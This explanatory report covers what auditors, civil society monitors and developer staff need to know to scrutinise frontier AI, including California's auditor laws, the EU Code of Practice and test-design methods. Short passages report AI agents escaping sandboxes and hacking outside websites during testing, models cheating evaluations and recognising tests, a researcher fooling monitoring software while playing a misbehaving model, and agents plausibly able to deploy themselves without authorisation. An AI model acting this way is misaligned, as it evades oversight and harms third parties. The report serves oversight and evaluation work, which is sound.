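# Shared competencies for auditors, civil society monitors and staff of frontier AI developers

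## Who scrutinises frontier AI developers, and what is a competency set?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Three groups check what these companies build and how they behave. External auditors are independent people or organisations that compare a developer's claims, systems and practices with stated criteria, usually with access that the public lacks. Civil society monitors are non-profit groups, journalists and independent researchers who watch developers on the public's behalf, mostly from outside the companies. Developer staff here means the employees who test, document, control or internally audit the company's systems and who deal with auditors and monitors.

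A competency set is a structured list of the knowledge, skills and principles a role requires, often divided into levels. Accountancy and nursing have had such lists for decades. It is not yet settled what the lists should contain for people who examine frontier AI, or how much of the content auditors, civil society monitors and developers' staff should share.

### One release, seen from three places

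Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes and repairs software. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a result crosses a threshold. Its staff conclude that the model falls below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and the developer says so in the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with the model. Auditors, civil society monitors and the developer's own staff all have reason to scrutinise that claim.

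Staff at a frontier AI developer can see nearly everything about a model, but they are paid by the company that wants to release it. They can read the training records, run the model with its safeguards switched off, ask how colleagues already use it inside the company, and repeat a test whose result looks odd. They produce the test results, the system card and some kind of advice to management on whether to release the model.

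An external auditor sees what the developer agrees to show, which varies widely. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), has had much more access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort.

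Access on that scale lets an auditor conclude more. With a capped connection and four days, the auditor of the imagined release can report little more than that the model failed certain hacking tasks. METR, which had far more information, concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad access let it describe the limits of the risk without the caveats in its earlier projects.

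The monitor starts on release day with the system card and the public version of the model. She can notice that the developer promised four tests in its safety framework but reported only three in the card. She can also try the public model, talk to former employees and compare the card with a competitor's. From this she can produce an article or a scorecard, complain to a regulator or testify to legislators. She probably cannot show that the hacking claim is false, because she never sees the model without its safeguards, but she can show that the published evidence is insufficient to support it. She also depends on the developer choosing to publish anything. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that the companies' disclosures are good but depend on goodwill.

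Organisations and people move between the roles of auditor, civil society monitor and developer employee. METR does an auditor's work with an auditor's access, but Barack Obama once praised it as a civil society organisation, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. This movement is one reason to think that the three groups share a good part of their skills. It is also why some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies.

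### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying. In the imagined release, the evaluation is the hacking tasks and the model's scores on them.

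An audit checks a claim against a set of criteria. An auditor might ask whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether the managers who decided on the release saw the results, and whether the testers did enough elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that nobody mistakes a low score for a lack of ability. Auditors may use evaluations to answer such questions, but they also read internal documents and interview people.

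Assurance is the confidence that someone else, such as a regulator or customer, can reasonably place in the claim once this work is done. Even a careful evaluation can provide little assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that AI models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being tested.

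Everyday usage often doesn't distinguish evaluation from auditing. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems, and NPR counts reviews of a company's safety protocols among evaluations. This is harmless for most purposes, but it matters a good deal when deciding who is competent. Someone who is very good at designing hacking tests may have no idea how to establish what a board of directors knew, and an experienced corporate auditor may not notice that the testers gave the model too few attempts.

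Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or management system meets set requirements. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that an organisation, such as a laboratory or audit firm, is competent to test, audit or certify. Registration means entry on an official list, such as the registry of AI auditors that a California law of September 2026 creates. How much skill an entry demonstrates depends on the list's rules. A person could hold a certificate from an accredited body and appear on a state register without ever having tested a frontier model.

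### What a competency looks like

A competency is a combination of knowledge, skill and values that lets a person do a defined task to a stated standard. "Understands AI safety" is not a competency because it doesn't specify a task, so nobody could say when a candidate had failed at it. The table gives an invented example for one task from the imagined release, which is to decide whether a low score on a hacking test means that the model cannot hack.

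| | Working under supervision | Leading the work |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the common reasons why a model scores below its real ability: too few attempts, missing tools, poor instructions, refusals | Knows how far each of these has shifted scores on comparable models, and how a model may behave when it recognises a test |
| Skill | Reads the logs of a finished test, repeats a sample of the tasks and lists every departure from the test plan | Designs a fresh attempt to draw out the model's ability and estimates how much further the score could rise |
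| Values | Records inconvenient results in full, including the team's own mistakes | Keeps a well-founded doubt in the final report when the developer asks for its removal |

The bottom row matters too, given how outside testing works at present. Developers let testers in voluntarily, so, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member who works on AI auditing bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they watch what they say because they hope the companies will have them back. An auditor who finds the weak spot in a test but leaves it out of the report has failed at the task despite having the knowledge and the skill.

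A full set would contain many such tables. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues have written guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, and they want audits to cover the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. No one person has all of this expertise, so a competency set for auditors has to describe a team and specify which parts every member needs and which parts one specialist can supply.

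### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the tests began to cause harm. Agents from leading developers escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked into outside websites, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026); agents also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July. METR later helped to investigate the break-in.

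That shifted what people expect of a tester, because poor skill can now lead to an attack on a third party and not just a wrong score. The timing of outside scrutiny also came into doubt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its makers', could do damage during training or internal tests, well before any release. If he is right, the auditor of the imagined release would arrive too late to prevent that damage.

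In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. But Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. Her objection also matters for competence, because the harms people choose to worry about determine which experts an audit team hires.

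Then, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and carries no penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

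1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside;
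4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of all the others.

Developer staff fill the first two layers and external auditors the third. Civil society monitors have no role in the scheme, and the text does not oblige the companies to publish audit reports, so monitors may have little information to use. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and reporting requirements are also missing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor. The signatories agreed instead to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices among themselves. Taken literally, this could leave the companies to decide what their own examiners need to know. A White House official who spoke to Curi before the signing saw little wrong with the companies taking the lead, since in the official's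 view they have the most expertise.

### A small field

The third layer depends on auditors, and there are not many. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME. It had around 35 when Barnes spoke to Business Insider, in an interview that Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* summarises. In October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight people to roughly 30 during 2026. Accenture and other large professional firms have begun to enter the field and could quickly expand it, though a consultancy's headcount is a poor guide to how many of its staff can test a frontier model.

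Money has come into the field faster than people have. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, against total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because at least part of a pledge can fall outside the year it is announced. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for example, announced about $17 million for its work from a single award, more than METR's contributions for that entire year. The growth is still large. Vals AI also announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. METR is funded by donations and states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it does use significant amounts of free access to their models.

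Safety staff inside the developers are more numerous, but still few compared with their colleagues. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. The figure is rough. The first three companies called it too low, but none of them supplied a better one.

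People disagree about what holds outside evaluators back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, specifically who pays the evaluators and whether an unfavourable report would lose them business. Barnes said that METR's problem was talent, because it had the funds but could not find enough researchers, with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Both can be true, and the two problems are connected. The people who already have the skills mostly work, or used to work, for the developers, so an evaluator that hires for skill alone takes on ties that make outsiders doubt its independence. Training people from elsewhere could avoid this, but somebody would have to write down what they must learn.

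As of October 2026, no adopted competency set appears to cover auditors, monitors and developer staff together. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. The requests that Jefferson Public Radio reports cover editorial control, conflicts of interest and access, but not what an evaluator should know. Existing material consists of frameworks for single roles, proposals that nobody has yet adopted, and a few laws and standards that set conditions for auditors.

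## What do laws and standards already require auditors to know?

A public body can examine auditors before they start work, as states do with accountants. A law can instead require auditors to publish their qualifications and let customers judge them, or require the audited company to choose a suitable auditor. Most current rules affecting AI auditors take one of these two weaker approaches, and some have little to do with frontier models.

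California has the most detailed rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. They make California the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who satisfy the state that they have the expertise.

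### California's compulsory register

AB 1405 applies to anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit". From 1 January 2029 they must be on the register. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

It is unclear how much frontier AI work fits this definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether the developer of the imagined coding model ran its promised tests would probably count. A group that only runs hacking tasks and reports the scores, without assessing whether the developer obeyed any law, may not be covered. The Government Operations Agency, the state body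 that runs the register, can adopt regulations and may have to decide which work counts.

The law also defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. That seems to leave out developers' staff who audit their own employer, as well as journalists and non-profit groups who examine a system card on their own initiative.

To register, an auditor gives the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
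- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The law requires no examination, minimum experience or certificate, so an auditor with no certifications could leave the certifications item blank and still register. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

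An earlier version of the bill would have given customers more information by requiring auditors to describe their protocols in enough detail for a third party to judge whether the audits followed recognised standards, and to supply documents supporting their claims of accuracy. The enacted version requires only references and a description, and auditors may redact trade secrets from both.

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to make sure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively" have the knowledge and skills to do the work well, along with any specialised expertise the subject needs. Applying this duty to the whole team suits frontier audits, but the auditor decides what the audit needs and whether the team has it. The agency may add professional standards on competence later. The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent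 appropriate standards are available", and few are available for frontier models.

The state checks auditors mainly after something has gone wrong. Any person can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. If an auditor commits a violation, the agency may remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, but it must first give them notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem.

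The system relies on complaints, so someone must be in a position to make them. The law requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company but does not require publication. An outside monitor may therefore never see a bad report, and a company that has received a favourable one has little reason to object. That leaves the auditor's own employees. The law forbids the auditor to stop them from reporting violations or to punish them for it. A junior tester who knows that nobody on her team understood the hacking tasks could be the most important safeguard in the scheme.

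### What the audit report and the conflict rules imply about skill

The required contents of an audit report say more about skill than the registration form does. Under AB 1405 the report must set out:

1. the scope and objectives of the audit;
2. the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
3. for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate;
4. whether the company has implemented and followed the internal safety standards within the scope of the audit;
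5. the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
6. a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The fifth item is probably the hardest to do well. An auditor who had four days and a capped connection to the imagined model would have to state those limits and know which conclusions they rule out. This requires understanding how far a score can rise with more attempts or better tools. An auditor without that knowledge could write an honest report and still leave out its most important limitation. The law also requires auditors to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could still reconstruct what the team did.

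The conflict rules also affect competence because they restrict who can be on the team. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate work that it materially designed or operated for the same company. No individual may seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. The auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

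An engineer who designs hacking tests at a frontier developer and then joins an audit organisation cannot audit those tests for a year, although she may understand their weaknesses better than anyone else. She could start on a competitor's tests at once. In a field this small, the restriction is a real loss to an audit team, but probably a bearable one. The enacted law bars auditors from taking a job with the audited company only while the audit is going on. The earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit.

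Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the independence and competence requirements if they follow their profession's existing rules, namely California's accountancy law and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The law also accepts a firm's report if it addresses the required subject matter and the firm follows those standards. When the agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

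There is a case for exempting accountants, because they already have enforceable duties of competence and due care, and a second set of rules could add cost without adding much protection. But the exemption also frees them from the clause on specialised expertise and from any competence standards the agency later adopts under the same provision. A large accounting firm that audits a frontier developer would instead have a general professional duty of competence, which its licensing board would enforce. It is unclear whether that board can recognise a badly designed test of a frontier model.

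### The voluntary IVO title

SB 813 goes further by requiring the state to decide whether an applicant is qualified. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods used in that assessment. Applicants must submit evidence of their competence and any documents the agency needs to check their claims, along with the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use.

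The agency writes the criteria for designation. At a minimum it must consider whether an applicant

- can assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise";
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company under assessment.

An IVO may accept market-rate fees from that company, but no payment may depend on the result. Who should pay auditors is a separate dispute.

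SB 813 requires proof of competence but does not define "sufficient" or specify what would count as proof. It does not name biology, cybersecurity or any other field in which an IVO needs experts, and it does not require a test of individuals. The agency must fill in the details after looking at existing standards and practices from governments, auditing bodies, auditors and AI companies.

Earlier versions were more specific. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises one in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Applicants would have had to explain how they would deal with cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. By June 2026 the plan had changed to a seven-member state commission, which would have written a minimum compliance standard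 and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes the IVOs in that version as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the minimum.

Legislators then dropped both the commission and its standards, which changes the skills an IVO needs. Under the June version, an IVO would have measured models against a standard the commission had published. Under the enacted law, it has to propose the measures itself and persuade the agency that they are sound. An organisation that runs other people's benchmarks carefully, but cannot tell when a benchmark has stopped being informative, ought to fail. The agency's officials need some of the same ability, or they won't notice when an applicant's plan is weak.

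The law requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and to report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are among the groups the agency consults "as appropriate". Developers are therefore guaranteed a part in the state's discussions of the criteria for their own auditors, while civil society monitors are not. Excluding the engineers would be a mistake, because they probably know more than anyone about how tests fail, but it would be reasonable to include monitors as well.

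The agency can suspend or end an IVO's title. Its procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters a good deal for frontier work because an auditor with deep access to a model is a target for thieves. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding.

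Developers do not have to use an IVO, because SB 813 expressly creates no duty to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state. The incentive to be audited comes from possible lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear.

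### Earlier deadlines

Both laws gave the agency a long time to prepare. Nine days after signing them, Newsom shortened it. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, requires the agency to publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. SB 813 itself allowed until 1 January 2028. The order also requires the agency to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, when AB 1405 allowed until 1 January 2029. (The summary on Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 for the register. The order's text supports December.)

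The order does not change the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029. The register should therefore exist for about 13 months before auditors have to be on it. A developer choosing an auditor in 2028 may find that some good ones have not registered.

Newsom also told the agency to send him recommendations by 16 November 2026, after consulting national experts. The recommendations were to cover whether large frontier developers should have IVOs on site, whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, whether frontier models should have a "kill switch" that IVOs check on an ongoing basis, and which loss-of-control incidents companies should have to report. The first three measures would give IVOs work that SB 813 does not. Verifying a kill switch is an engineering task that takes different skills from reading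 a risk assessment, and a team able to do one may be unable to do the other.

### The November 2026 recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. Random Lengths News lists four experts who advised on it: Jason Goldman, the first White House Chief Digital Officer; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology.

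Nothing in the report is law. On competence, it mainly proposes that the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and be able to revoke the licence of any that fails to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

SB 813 already lets the agency withdraw an IVO's title, but the loss would be more serious under the report's proposal. An organisation that loses its title under SB 813 can carry on auditing as long as it stays on the register, because developers are not required to use an IVO. The report proposes making independent testing compulsory and giving that work to licensed organisations, so an IVO without a licence would presumably lose its main business. The word "maintain" also matters, because techniques for testing frontier models go out of date within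 months, and a team that deserved its licence in 2027 might not deserve it in 2029. The state would need some way to check, such as inspecting the auditors' work.

The report's proposals would also change the auditor's job. According to UA.News, licensed organisations would turn state standards into testing procedures, carry out continuing assessments, have sufficient access to models and give regulators unredacted findings. Writing a test procedure from a broadly worded standard is harder than following an existing procedure. For example, a standard might require that a model give no serious help to someone attacking a power grid. The auditor would have to decide which tasks represent such an attack, how much help is serious, and how many failed attempts it takes to conclude that the model can't give that help.

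Another recommendation is to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, rather than letting developers choose their own, to make auditors more independent. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assignment would also make the competence criteria more important, because an official who has to send someone to test a model's biological abilities needs to know which organisations have biologists. A single pass mark for all IVOs would not provide that information.

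Accounts differ on whom the rules would cover. UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models, while Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) refers to all AI developers. The difference matters because the field has so few auditors. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January.

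### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California has rules for auditors but no general duty to hire one. If audits become mandatory before there are enough competent auditors, companies in a hurry may accept whoever is available. Without a duty to be audited, though, few auditors may apply for a title that recognizes good ones.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to the policy tracker PRIA, its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations would be feasible, with a report due on 1 November 2026. The bill does not license these organisations, which would check AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

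### The EU Code's test for evaluators

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering the skills that frontier testing needs. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most advanced ones.

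The Code treats the provider's own testers and external testers separately. Internal evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Indications of this include a doctorate or recognised publications in a relevant field, experience designing a widely used evaluation method for the risk, or three years of applied work in the area. None of these is required, and equivalent experience can count.

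External evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have adequate information security and agree to protect confidential business information. For the imagined coding model, the evaluators would need, between them, to know both hacking and how to evaluate language models.

This describes competence better than either Californian law does, but the checking is weaker than in SB 813. The provider picks the evaluator and justifies the choice in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. No public body examines evaluators beforehand. A provider may also go without an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it has searched early and openly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether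 the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but a provider with very strict views on who is qualified could end up with less outside scrutiny.

### Why a management-system certificate is not enough

International standards offer a more formal check, but of an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern its use or development of AI. An organisation can hire a certification body to audit this system and certify that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, adding AI-specific conditions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

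The general standard requires a certification body to define the knowledge and skills that each function needs, assess its people against them, and keep monitoring their performance, including by watching auditors at work. If the certification body seeks accreditation, an outside accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, also checks it and continues to examine competence over time.

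This competence, however, is the ability to audit a management system. Suppose a certification auditor visits the developer of the coding model. She asks whether the company has a procedure for testing dangerous abilities, who is responsible for it, whether staff followed it, and what happened when they found a problem. The company produces good records on every point. She can correctly certify the system even if the procedure allowed the model only three attempts at each hacking task, when thirty would have revealed a much higher success rate. To spot this, she would have to judge the test itself, which certifying a management system doesn't require.

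The certificate may also cover only part of a company, and it is held by the audited company rather than the auditor. It shows that the company manages its own AI work in an orderly way. If the company also sells audits, the certificate is no evidence that its staff can draw out a frontier model's full ability. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is stronger evidence about a certifier's staff, but it too concerns management-system audits.

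Confusion is quite likely in California, where an auditor could list an ISO certificate or accreditation on the AB 1405 register and a customer could take it for proof of technical skill. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept existing audits and assessments that satisfy its requirements, to avoid duplicated work. The summary on Mondaq lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that may save organisations money this way, but notes that equivalence is not automatic. The agency could reasonably accept such evidence about an applicant's governance, but it should ask for other evidence of technical expertise, such as past evaluations or a practical test.

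### Britain's plan and Malta's precedent

In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems of all kinds. The government considered certifying or registering professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It judged the field's standards too immature for some of these measures, and chose to start with the groundwork for a profession. A group from industry, professional bodies and elsewhere would develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills and competencies framework, and would work out what information auditors need from companies. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

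Like the proposed Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, this plan does not legally bind auditors. But the order of work is sensible, because a state that begins with a licence must either write the competence criteria in a hurry or leave them vague. The drawback of the British approach is that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor in the meantime.

Under laws passed in 2018, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority registers "systems auditors", who review technology for owners that want the authority's certification. Auditors need the authority's approval before they can do this work, and the authority considers their qualifications and integrity when it decides. The scheme began with blockchain systems, and the authority later extended it to AI. It shows that a small state can vet technology auditors in advance, but it offers little guidance on what auditors of frontier models should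 know, because it was developed around blockchain and certification was voluntary for owners.

The table compares the instruments on whether someone other than the auditor and its customer examines competence before the work begins, which is the point that matters most for a competency set.

| Instrument | Status | Treatment of competence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Disclosure of certifications and methods; a duty to field a competent team; no entry test | The state agency, mainly after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants |
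| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Test before designation, with content still to come | The state agency |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Proposal | Licence that the state can revoke for weak expertise | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Criteria for evaluators; no entry test | The provider, which justifies its choice to the AI Office |
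| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary standard, published in 2025 | Test of the ability to audit management systems | An accreditation body |
| UK roadmap | Government plan | Skills framework to be developed; no test yet | Nobody yet |
| Malta's systems auditors | In law since 2018 | Test before approval, for technology audits in general | The Malta Digital Innovation Authority |

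## What must an auditor know to test a frontier model?

The EU Code and California's SB 813 call for technical expertise in testing models, but neither breaks that expertise down. Government institutes that test models themselves have begun to do so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members come from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that draft is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

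The network's guidance covers automatically scored tests. It leaves out much of what a frontier audit involves, including assessment by subject experts, the interpretation of results and most of the special problems of testing agents. An auditor must be able to handle these too. For example, the external auditor of the coding model imagined earlier has to decide whether a low score on hacking tasks supports the developer's claim.

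### From a decision to a test

The auditor should start with the decision that her result will inform, which is whether the developer may release the model under its own safety framework. NAAIMES advises evaluators to settle the purpose first and then define the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure, along with anything the definition leaves out. For example, the auditor could replace "hacking ability", which is too loose, with "taking over a small company's network without human help, starting from one compromised computer". This definition leaves out tricking an employee into handing over a password, which the auditor can note in her report.

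The developer's score might come from capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are cheap to run and easy to mark. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that such puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. For a threshold about taking over networks, a result on a test like The Last Ones is much better evidence than a puzzle score.

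A well-chosen test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was poor at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. An auditor has to be able to read the logs of failed runs, because scores alone don't show where a model got stuck.

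A test can also become too easy. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in a set of short hacking problems on every attempt. The set could no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

Marking needs the same scrutiny. NAAIMES warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to test what a machine can mark instead of what they wanted to know. A computer can easily check whether a model captured a flag, but not whether its plan of attack was good. If a second language model marks the plans, the auditor should ask how often its marks agreed with those of human experts on a sample.

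### Drawing out the model's full ability

The low score could be due to the developer's limit on either the number of attempts or the amount of computing work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such limits on up to 12 frontier models, using seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The researchers measured computing work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the main experiment, a model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual limits. It could also continue from a summary when its earlier work grew too long, and keep submitting new answers.

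Scores rose substantially with the larger budgets on some benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks and expert-level mathematics, and improved less on others. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, and an auditor who relies on it might conclude that progress has slowed.

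The right token budget depends on what the test is meant to measure, and it is not always the largest. AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its network simulations and expects that performance would still improve beyond that. The larger budget is better for estimating what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, which is closer to what the developer's threshold is about.

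If the developer replies that extra tokens made no difference, the auditor should ask why. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on steps and poor handling of long transcripts can all make a score level off before the model has reached its limit. They also compared runs in which the model was told whether each answer was correct with runs in which it was not. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so such feedback seems fair in a hacking test, but it would be harder to justify in a test of medical advice.

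An auditor needs to check separately for refusals, because a refused task counts as a failure but doesn't show whether the model could do it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. To support a claim about underlying ability, an auditor normally needs the developer to supply a version of the model that does not refuse.

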